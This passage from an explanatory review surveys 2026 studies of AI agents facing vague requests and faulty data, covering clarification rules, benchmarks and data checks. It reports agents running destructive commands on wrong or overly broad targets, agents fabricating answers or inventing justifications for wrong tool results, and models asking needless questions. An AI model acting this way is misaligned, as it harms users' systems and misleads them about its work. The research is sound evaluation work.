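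Prevention also had a drawback. The team told a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to write down what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but the model sent a question back to the user in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data were fully labelled and there was nothing to ask, it still asked in 21 of 53 cases. Always asking would have produced 41 appropriate responses, compared with 29 for the check, so the result is little evidence that the check can tell good data from bad.

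Yadav and colleagues state that their studies show how these failures arise, not how often. They did not measure what real users leave unsaid, and their percentages come from questions they built to be ambiguous. The figures in the first study are illustrative, and language models did most of the marking, with a human check of 50 answers. The most convincing results are the comparisons in which only one thing changed, such as the order of two columns.

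### Commands on the wrong target

An agent that runs commands can act on an unstated interpretation of a request and do damage before anyone reads its answer. A command to delete a branch of a code repository removes exactly the branch the agent names, whether or not the user meant that one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Each family has one intended safe action and 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the work affects a contained system or a shared one.

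A program compared each system before and after the run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object, and excess scope if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. The five agents made at least one of these mistakes in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

Vague targets did the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the actions were safe, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several objects. Much of that drop comes from the test's design, because an agent cannot know which object the user has in mind. The agents' decision to act anyway is more revealing. With the vaguest targets, they acted in 36.4 to 81.3% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with 51.7 to 82.9% when the target was unique. They also did not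 hold back when a mistake would have spread to shared or live systems. Pooled across agents, they acted in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

Even when the target was named, 31.4% of the actions exceeded the necessary scope. Excess scope occurred in 14.4 to 37.6% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a file or a ticket. It occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting often governs many services.

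Ji and colleagues used small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and turned off the confirmation step that many coding tools offer. The rates they report are therefore for agents working unsupervised on deliberately vague instructions. Today's best agents, or the same agents with a person approving each command, might do considerably better.

### Vague questions to research agents

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began by examining what real users leave out when they question a research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. For two weeks, three junior researchers put their own questions to such an agent and rephrased them until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on time, place, population or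 field, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, gave both versions to three agents, and graded every answer against the original question. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the agents' average scores from 0.61–0.84 to 0.22–0.33. Some loss was inevitable because no agent can recover a detail missing from the question.

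The loss did not show in the citations. When the reports answered the wrong question, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly for either of the two agents tested on this. That share was only about half for one agent and 70% for the other to begin with.

One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. The answer to the full question scored 0.83. When the question didn't mention tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and the score halved. Leaving out a detail didn't lower the score when the agent's default matched it. A question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema scored full marks without the words "moderate-to-severe", because the agent covered severe cases anyway.

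These defaults probably come from associations the agents learned in training. When details were missing, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more could not be traced to the question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. Even with the vaguest questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 48 to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark, and they asked the user in at most 18%.

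## Asking the user or stating an assumption

An agent that notices an ambiguity in a request can ask about it, or choose the more likely reading and state that assumption in the answer. For the savings question, it could ask whether the user wants the bank balance or its purchasing power, or report 13,382.26 and add that this figure ignores inflation. Asking every time would interrupt users over details that hardly matter to them.

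### When a question is worth its cost

Under decision theory, the agent should ask when acting on the user's reply instead of its best guess would reduce the expected loss by more than the loss from asking the question itself.

Suppose a wrong answer causes the user a loss of 100 and a question causes a loss of 10, both in the same units of money or trouble. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the bank balance and a 30% chance that they want the purchasing power. If it guesses the balance, the expected loss is 0.30 × 100 = 30. A clear reply would reduce that to zero, so the agent should accept the loss of 10 and ask. If the chances were 95% and 5%, the expected loss from guessing would be only 5. The agent should then proceed and state its assumption, which adds almost no trouble and lets the user correct it.

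When a request has two possible readings and the user's reply would be reliable, the agent should ask if (1 − p)L > c, where p is the probability of the likelier reading, L is the loss from a wrong answer and c is the loss from asking. In the example, the agent should ask if p is below 90%. If L were 1,000, that threshold would rise to 99%, and the agent should ask even when p is 95%. An agent that uses the same threshold for every request ignores this difference in stakes.

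Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. Call this set of probabilities b, and let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under it. For each candidate question q, the model estimates how likely each reply y is and what the probabilities would become after that reply, written b_y. The value of the question is then

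VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible replies. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds its cost, and repeats the procedure after each reply. The team tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and vague shopping requests. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative, such as a confidence threshold or a fixed number of questions.

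### Unknown odds and users who cannot answer

The rule depends on odds that the agent may get wrong. If the true odds are 70 to 30 but the agent believes they are 95 to 5, it proceeds, and the expected loss is 30 instead of 10. The opposite mistake leads to a needless question and a loss of 10 instead of 5. An agent that never thinks of the second reading gives it a probability of zero, so it won't ask however high the stakes are. This may be the most common failure, since the research agents tested by Wen and colleagues often showed no sign of noticing that a detail was missing.

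Inaccurate probabilities may also explain why Dong and colleagues' procedure could score worse than asking nothing. In a game that awarded 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the procedure when each question deducted 0.05 points, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the procedure should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

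The user may not know the answer either. If two readings have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and acting on the wrong one loses 100 units, assuming the likelier reading has an expected loss of 30. A question that the user can answer with probability a reduces that loss by 30a. If asking itself loses 10 units, it is worthwhile only when a is above one third. A wrong reply does more damage than no answer. If the user picks the wrong reading one time in five, the expected loss after the reply is 20, so the reduction of 10 only offsets the loss from asking.

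### Long tasks with details removed

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents perform on long tasks when details are missing, and how much of that loss they can recover by asking questions. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. A language model divided each task description into segments and labelled them as goal, constraint, input or context. It also scored how critical each segment was and how easily an agent could guess it.

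The team then deleted one or two segments and ran agents on the resulting variants. In some variants the agents always failed, in others the outcome varied, and in the rest they reliably inferred what was missing. The team discarded variants that had become a different valid task, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses its age limits, which left 285. Agents attempted each one three times, with and without a tool for asking the user. A language model played the user, knew the deleted text, and answered only questions about it.

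The table shows the results for MCP-Atlas. The middle three columns give the percentage of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Language model | Full description | Details removed | Details removed, agent could ask | Trials with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 or 77 | 63 |
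| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Pu and colleagues report two different gains for Gemini 3 Pro. Across the five models, the tool recovered 43 to 67% of the loss. The scores of 100 reflect how the team selected tasks, keeping only those that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so a rerun with the full description might also score below 100. The team also chose the mix of variants, and agents had always failed in half of them. The drop therefore shows how much a missing detail can lower scores, but not how much it lowers them on average.

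On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 81% of trials and improved from 69 to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. A language model reviewed the trials that included questions and rated the asking excessive in 38% of GPT-5.2's, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. On TheAgentCompany, no model gained more than about 7 points from the tool for asking questions, although GPT-5.2 used it in 87% of trials.

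Agents respond to what they are told about how much a question would inconvenience the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its gain in partial credit was 25.6 points with the first prompt and 16.7 with the second. Vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than missing information. They often made a confident wrong assumption when "the file" replaced a file's name, whereas deleting information could make the gap easier to notice.

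### Asking early enough

A reply helps less once the agent has built on the wrong assumption. An agent that spends 30 steps on a report by calendar quarter has to start again when it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 84 of the LHAW variants. In each run, they disabled the question tool and inserted a message with the missing detail after a set percentage of the steps that the agent usually needed with full instructions.

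The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A case is one task variant attempted by one language model, and each row has between 18 and 31 cases.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
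| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but on MCP-Atlas, supplying it at 30% or 50% raised success by only 3 points over supplying none, a difference of about one case. They also state that a detail supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro even the message sent latest in the run helped. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded too rarely for timing to make a clear difference. The safest conclusion is that agents should settle the goal within the first few steps.

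In a separate test, three agents each ran 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. In LHAW, the same three models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of trials on the same benchmark, so asking rates depend heavily on the set-up.

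### Choosing useful questions

An agent can achieve as much with fewer questions if it chooses them well. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small language model, CLARITI, to write questions about bug reports from which they had removed details. A simulated user answered the questions, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug. The agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs without questions and 41.6% with the full reports. It fixed 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per bug, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. That difference is only three bugs, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions.

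CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were specific to the bug, that the bug report didn't already answer, that the user could answer, and that asked for the details most useful for fixing it. Most users can share an error message, but few could explain the order in which a program's components run. Of CLARITI's questions, 26% were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. But something else probably contributed to the fall, because the share of answerable questions was nearly the same without the reward (34%) as with it (37%), and GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% success with a 34% share. The team also counted a question as answerable only if the full report contained the answer,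 but a real user might know more than they wrote down.

A question can be easy for the user to answer without helping the agent decide. Suppose two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose a flight, while asking about an arrival deadline might. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *CLEAT*, where they measure a question's value by its effect on the outcome. They run the agent from the same point in a task several times with the question answered and several times without it, then compare the average scores.

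This measure also reflects how well the agent uses the reply. One simulated user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane", and the untrained model copied the phrase into a flight search, which failed. After training, it chose an itinerary that met the preference.

CLEAT also distinguishes asking often from asking when needed. Its tests included IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions. After training, the agent, a small model named Qwen3-4B, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so CLEAT also reports how often the agent correctly chose whether to ask, across both kinds of instruction. This accuracy rose from 65.74% before training to 83.95% after. Some methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy.

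### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models still rarely ask the user. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks in four harnesses. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. Agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The asking rate depended more on the harness than on the model.

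Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but only 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the missing detail was a constraint, such as a ban on reading certain data, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke the constraint in every one of those runs. This is partly because the scoring held agents to rules they had not been given.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so the team estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when a constraint was missing. Agents seem to ask mostly when they can't continue, and much less when they could continue but perhaps shouldn't.

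*PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers still newer models that operate a computer for a simulated user. On tasks that required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked the user a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and only 24% were about one the user had left out. When an agent did ask about an omitted requirement on the information tasks, it eventually met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

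A low asking rate doesn't always mean that an agent guesses silently. Claude Opus 5.5 never guessed silently with the Indian funds, and GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the instructions about when to ask in *MultiVerse*. But today's best agents seem unable to decide for themselves when interrupting the user is worthwhile.

### Simulated users

In all the experiments where agents received replies, a language model played the user. In LHAW, this user replied at once, knew the missing detail and never got annoyed. Real people are less helpful, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. One simulator gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn, while people gave 2.6. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) summarises earlier research that found simulated users were also less likely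 to abandon a conversation.

The gains from asking are therefore probably smaller with real users, although simulated users can also make mistakes that make asking look worse. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Cases with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29.

### Alternatives to a question

Instead of asking, an agent can answer under every reading. For the savings question, it could report a balance of 13,382.26 and add that, with 2% inflation, this will buy what 12,120.72 buys today. The user gets the right figure without an interruption. This works well with two readings but becomes unwieldy with more. If a question about a fund's returns leaves open which of two plans, two payment patterns and three periods the user means, it has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 answers.

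Sometimes the agent can leave the choice open in what it produces. One instruction in *CLEAT* called for a script to calculate an average from a data file, without naming the column. The untrained model's script always used the first column, while the trained model's script let the user choose. Neither approach suits an action such as deleting a branch, because the agent can't carry out every interpretation of an instruction.

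In a restatement, the agent tells the user what it is about to do and waits for approval. The user can then catch an instruction the agent overlooked or an interpretation it never questioned, which the agent would not have known to ask about. The wording has to be specific. "I will calculate the value after five years" repeats the user's ambiguity, while "I will calculate the bank balance, without adjusting for inflation" resolves it.

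None of the experiments above tested restatement, but we can use the decision rule to estimate when it would help. Suppose that reading a restatement adds a loss of 2 and that users catch a wrong reading four times in five. At 70 to 30, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, slightly better than the 10 for a question. If users catch only half of the wrong readings, the expected loss rises to 17, and the agent should ask instead. Whether the agent should restate therefore depends on how often users notice a wrong assumption. Having the agent write down its interpretation only for itself is no substitute, since the small model began to ask needless questions when Yadav and colleagues told it to do this.

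For recurring tasks, a developer can require certain fields before the calculation runs. A savings tool could require the compounding frequency, whether the rate is nominal or effective, and whether the result should be in future or today's money. Each field would accept only listed values. The agent then doesn't need to notice missing information itself, but this covers only the gaps that the developer foresaw.

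The evidence for required fields is limited. Required fields helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests by Yadav and colleagues, but only when the record held the value. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar check for systems in which several agents pass work to each other. The check lists the required fields and confirms the permitted ranges. In 824 logs, they attributed 29.1% of the errors at these handoffs to missing details, such as a unit or a condition. However, they tested a module that asks short questions between agents, which improved accuracy by up to 4.69%, so the effect of the fields alone is unknown. A sensible design would include "unknown" among the permitted values and have the software ask the user for the value whenever the agent selects it.

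## Faulty input data

An agent can understand a request and still calculate from incorrect data. Suppose it has to find the mean weight of three patients from a table that lists 70, 80 and 165 under "weight (kg)". The exact mean is 105. But a nurse entered the last weight in pounds, and 165 pounds is 74.8 kg, so the correct mean is about 75 kg. A check that accepts any weight from 0 to 300 would not catch the error.

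Lowering the upper limit to 150 kg would catch this error, but it would also reject a patient who really weighs 165 kg. It would still accept 132, which is the weight in pounds of someone who weighs 60 kg.

### Where the evidence of a fault lies

Data faults differ in what someone would have to look at to find them.

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | A blank weight | The cell itself |
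| Placeholder value | 999 for "not measured" | The cell, if the reader knows the convention |
| Outlier | A weight of 700 kg | The cell and general knowledge |
| Mixed units | 165 pounds in a column of kilograms | The patient's other measurements or the original record |
| Contradiction between fields | A discharge date before the admission date | The two cells together |
| Stale record | A weight from last year | The date of the measurement |
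| Wrong file | Weights from another ward | The file's origin or the patients' identifiers |
| Wrong value from an upstream tool | A lookup that returns 84 for a patient who weighs 70 | A repeated lookup or a second source |

An agent that sees only the table of weights can find a blank, a placeholder or an impossible date, but it can't tell that a weight is a year old unless the table includes dates. A more capable language model would have the same limitation.

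The same fault can be obvious or go unnoticed, depending on the software. If the third weight is blank, a program that skips blanks returns a mean of 75 kg, one that treats them as zero returns 50 kg, and one that requires a number may stop with an error. A placeholder of 999 gives an absurd mean of 383 kg, while a placeholder of −1 gives a plausible 49.7 kg.

Faults like these are common in business data. Nagle, Redman and Sammon (2017), cited in Besanson's *SARC-DQ* (2026), found at least one serious error in 47% of newly created records. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents a benchmark that imitates the dirty, duplicated and inconsistently formatted data its designers had seen in companies. The best agent got 57% of the questions right. But the questions also required agents to combine several databases and interpret free text, so faulty data explains only some of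 the failures.

### Tables with planted faults

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added faults to clean tables to isolate the effect of faulty data. Data scientists supplied 53 questions about real tables in fields such as health and education. For each question, the team wrote programs that insert up to five types of fault: missing entries, bad values such as −1 or "TEST", implausible outliers, inconsistent formats such as "22 lbs" beside "22 pounds", and contradictions such as an end time before the start time. Each program changes at most 10% of the rows and places the fault where a naive calculation would go wrong.

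The program also produces a repaired table, which the team uses to compute the correct answer. Sometimes the repair restores a value that can be calculated from other cells, such as a body-mass index from height and weight. When that isn't possible, the repair drops the row.

The prompt warned the models about all five types of fault. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models got right when they could run Python.

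| Language model | Clean table | Missing entries | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

Since o4-mini got every question right on the clean tables, its failures on the others almost certainly come from the faults. Contradictions were the hardest type of fault for all three models, probably because each cell looks normal until someone compares it with another. With Python, o4-mini got 67.6% of the questions right when the repair was to drop rows, but only 44.8% when it had to work out the missing or wrong value. Gu and colleagues observed that models often ran a generic routine, such as deleting every incomplete row, without necessarily identifying what was wrong.

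These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 154 of the faulty tables. Human reviewers first found every fault that affected the answer and worked out how to repair it. The agents then received each table in three versions: unchanged, with those faults marked, and with them repaired.

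| Language model, with Python | Unchanged (% correct) | Faults marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |

Marking the faults raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points, and the gains are statistically uncertain. Repairing them raised it by a further 39 to 59 points. These agents could do the calculation, but even when they knew which cells were wrong, they often didn't make the right repair. Each question has one correct repair by design, but real tables often allow several, so an agent may also have to justify its choice.

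Without Python, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant faulty row in 60.6% of tables when those rows were near the end, but in only 43.9% when they were near the start, even though the tables' contents were identical. With Python, the difference was not statistically significant.

To address this, the team had a language model inspect five shuffled copies of each table, then gave an agent the combined list of suspected faults and detailed instructions for checking and repairing them. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models. With Qwen Plus, the five inspections together found every relevant faulty row in 111 of 141 tables, but the agent still gave a wrong answer for 39 of those. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may well do better.

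### Corrupted and irrelevant files

Sometimes an agent should reject a whole file. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the genetic variant that caused a case of cystic fibrosis. One version of each task had a corrupted input file, and another had an added decoy file. An agent built on GPT-5.2 identified the corrupted input in 7 of the 10 tasks and wrongly used the decoy in 2.

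Both decoy errors came from careless file selection. In a genome comparison, the agent's code loaded every file with a certain ending, including data from an organism that didn't belong in the analysis. In a study of microbial communities, the agent used a database of viruses instead of the bacterial one the task required.

The agent often continued after identifying a corrupted file. In three of the seven tasks (on bacterial evolution, human genetic variants and microbial communities), it flagged the problem but continued, usually by trying another analysis or downloading reference data. In a fourth, which measured gene activity, it continued until a later tool failed because its input was unusable. The best response came in a study of individual muscle cells, where the agent identified the corrupted data and stopped.

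An agent is sometimes right to continue when its input data is faulty. If a standard reference genome is damaged, the best solution may be to download a fresh copy and tell the user. But a patient's own sample can't be replaced this way. In the cystic fibrosis task, the agent didn't detect that the information about the samples was scrambled, and it reported a wrong result.

The team ran each test only once, so 7 out of 10 is a rough figure. Some of the corrupted files were unreadable, which made the fault easy to notice. Files that load normally but contain scientifically impossible values are a harder test, and agents may miss more of them.

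### Wrong values from an upstream tool

In a long task, the result of one tool becomes the input to the next. If the first result is wrong, the final answer will be wrong even if every later tool computes correctly.

An early study of this problem, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), gave language models a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it, and their accuracy usually fell far below their accuracy without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

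Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested whether agents check such results and what happens when they are required to. They gave 31 mathematics problems to agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and replaced one tool result in each with a plausible wrong one. For example, a solver might return only one of an equation's two roots. The agents worked under four policies. Each percentage is the share of correct answers among the runs in which the agent received the wrong result.

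| Verification policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to check | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| The agent must reconsider its answer before submitting it | 100 | 100 |
| The agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| The agent may verify a result by a different method | 79.3 | 84.6 |

The optional policies helped little because agents often didn't check. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the alternative method in 19 of 55, although they sometimes checked in other ways. Across both policies, agents were right in 76 of the 78 runs where they made any kind of check and in 12 of the 31 where they made none. Agents may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking.

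The perfect scores for mandatory reconsideration also call for some caution, because the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools and the interference affected only one call per run. In 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with mandatory reconsideration, the agent repeated the call and got the true value. A tool with a persistent bug would give the same wrong result again. Under this policy, each model also treated a correct result as suspect in 1 of 31 runs.

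Most business data can't be checked by recomputing it, as a mathematical result can. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted wrong values in nine e-commerce workflows based on real ones. In their example, a user mainly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the tool that summarises the user's interests returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The value has the right format and nothing signals an error, but any recommendation based on it will be wrong.

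The team chose 167 points in the workflows and made three versions of each: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure such as an error message. Ten language models took over from that point. They completed 72 to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51 to 56% with the obvious failure, and 28 to 40% with the wrong value. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the wrong value, at 40%. The models detected between 21 and 34% of the wrong values.

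The most damaging errors were categories that were too broad or too narrow. Models completed only 14% of tasks with these errors, perhaps because noticing them requires considering the rest of the user's history.

As in *BioAgent Bench*, noticing a fault wasn't enough. Models that noticed the wrong value completed 66% of the tasks when they called the tool again and 39% when they didn't. By design, repeating the original call in this test always returned the correct value. Some agents retrieved the right information and then replaced it with their own guess.

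The team also required the agents to consider whether to verify each tool result before using it. This more than tripled how often GLM-5.2 called the original tool again. But success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. Mandatory reflection worked much better in *When Tools Lie*, probably because those agents could work out the right answer themselves.

### Records that are out of date

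Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of *RITE* because an agent usually has no evidence that a value is old. Agents can overlook this evidence even when they have it. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and had the lookup tool return the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, along with its year. Three agents reported this figure as the current population. On average, the agents passed half of the ten tests with stale data.

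Retrying doesn't help with stale data, because the source returns the same old record. For the weakest agent in the study, built on a Llama model, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The agent's pass rate on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 whatever remedy the team applied.

Besanson tested the case where the agent has no evidence of an error. The agent had to decide how much stock to order at a given price, and some prices were out of date or otherwise wrong in ways the record didn't show. Information about each price's age and origin existed, but the agent didn't receive it. Given these faulty prices, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a substantially wrong order in 60% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 62%. Neither model ever flagged a problem, nor did the two models priced between them. The comparison covers a single task and one company's models,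 but the same limit applies more generally because even a better model can't use information it doesn't have.

In a pilot, stale prices did not affect an agent that barely considered the price. Its orders were poor either way. A more competent agent based its orders on the price, so it made the wrong order when the price was wrong.

### Checks on the data and their gaps

**Schema and range tests** compare each value with the expected type, format and limits. They can also check relationships between fields, such as whether a discharge date comes after the admission date. *VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) runs such tests after an agent has cleaned a dataset, to look for remaining gaps, duplicates and accidentally deleted data.

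These tests miss plausible errors, such as the 165. In a table of thousands of adult weights, entries in pounds might form a second cluster at about 2.2 times the typical weight, but three rows are too few to show a pattern. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system that inspects source data and checks each transformation as an agent works. Faulty transformations affected 3.7% of the answers it delivered, compared with 12.4% for a rival system. But 28.1% of its delivered answers contained a silent error of some kind, compared with 41.8% for the rival.

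**Unit-carrying values** store the unit with the number, as in "165 lb". When a program adds this value to a weight in kilograms, it either converts it or rejects the operation. With conversion, the mean of 70 kg, 80 kg and 165 lb is 74.9 kg. This protection fails if the stored unit is wrong. If the import program labels every weight as kilograms, the software will accept 165 lb as 165 kg.

None of the experiments above tested values with units, but Besanson's results show the financial cost of having no unit check. He compared a reviewer that saw only the contents of each record with a gate that also checked the record's age, origin and structure before the agent could act. Both missed all 100 silent unit changes and all 100 plausible outliers. The unit changes accounted for 83% of the avoidable financial loss, so the gate didn't reduce the total loss even though it caught many other faults.

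**Cross-source reconciliation** compares a value with an independent record. A second clinic's note of 75 kg would immediately expose the error in the 165. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that connect databases, documents and dashboards, which makes such comparisons possible. Both of Besanson's safeguards caught every contradiction between sources.

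Agreement between two sources is weak evidence that they are right if both copied the same original or if both omit the same fees, as the law firm's two sets of records do in *APEX-Accounting*. When sources conflict, the conflict doesn't show which one is right. Besanson cites 2013 research by Li, Dong and colleagues in which online sources conflicted on about 70% of the items compared, so a check that stopped the agent at every conflict would often be unusable.

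**Provenance**, the recorded history of a value, which NASA calls its input pedigree, is the main defence against stale records and wrong files. Besanson's gate caught all 100 stale records, while the reviewer that saw only their contents caught none. The gate relied on each record's date, and its ability to catch stale records collapsed when the dates were removed. Provenance does not establish that a value is true. The 165 is still wrong because it is in pounds, even if the hospital knows which nurse entered it and when.

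**A rule to stop** determines what happens after a check or an agent finds a fault. *BioAgent Bench* suggests that developers shouldn't leave this decision entirely to the agent. In VDSAgents, the software allows three attempts to repair code that fails its tests, then calls in a person or returns to planning. Tools can help by refusing to return incomplete results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused a request, but made up an answer in as many as 38% of runs when the tool returned partial data.

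An agent that stopped for every suspected fault would stop too often. In the tests by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, five inspections by Qwen Plus flagged suspicious rows in 10 of 13 tables where no fault affected the answer. It would be better for the agent to stop only when the suspected fault could change the answer. In one of the *RITE* workflows, the question was whether users watched for more than 60 seconds on average, so it made no difference whether the true figure was 64 or 77. For the patients' weights, the mean is 75 if the last entry is in pounds and 105 if it is in kilograms, so the agent should stop and ask. Jiang and colleagues similarly clean a dataset in several reasonable ways and compare the results. This approach can't help with a fault that nobody suspects.

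### Data altered on purpose

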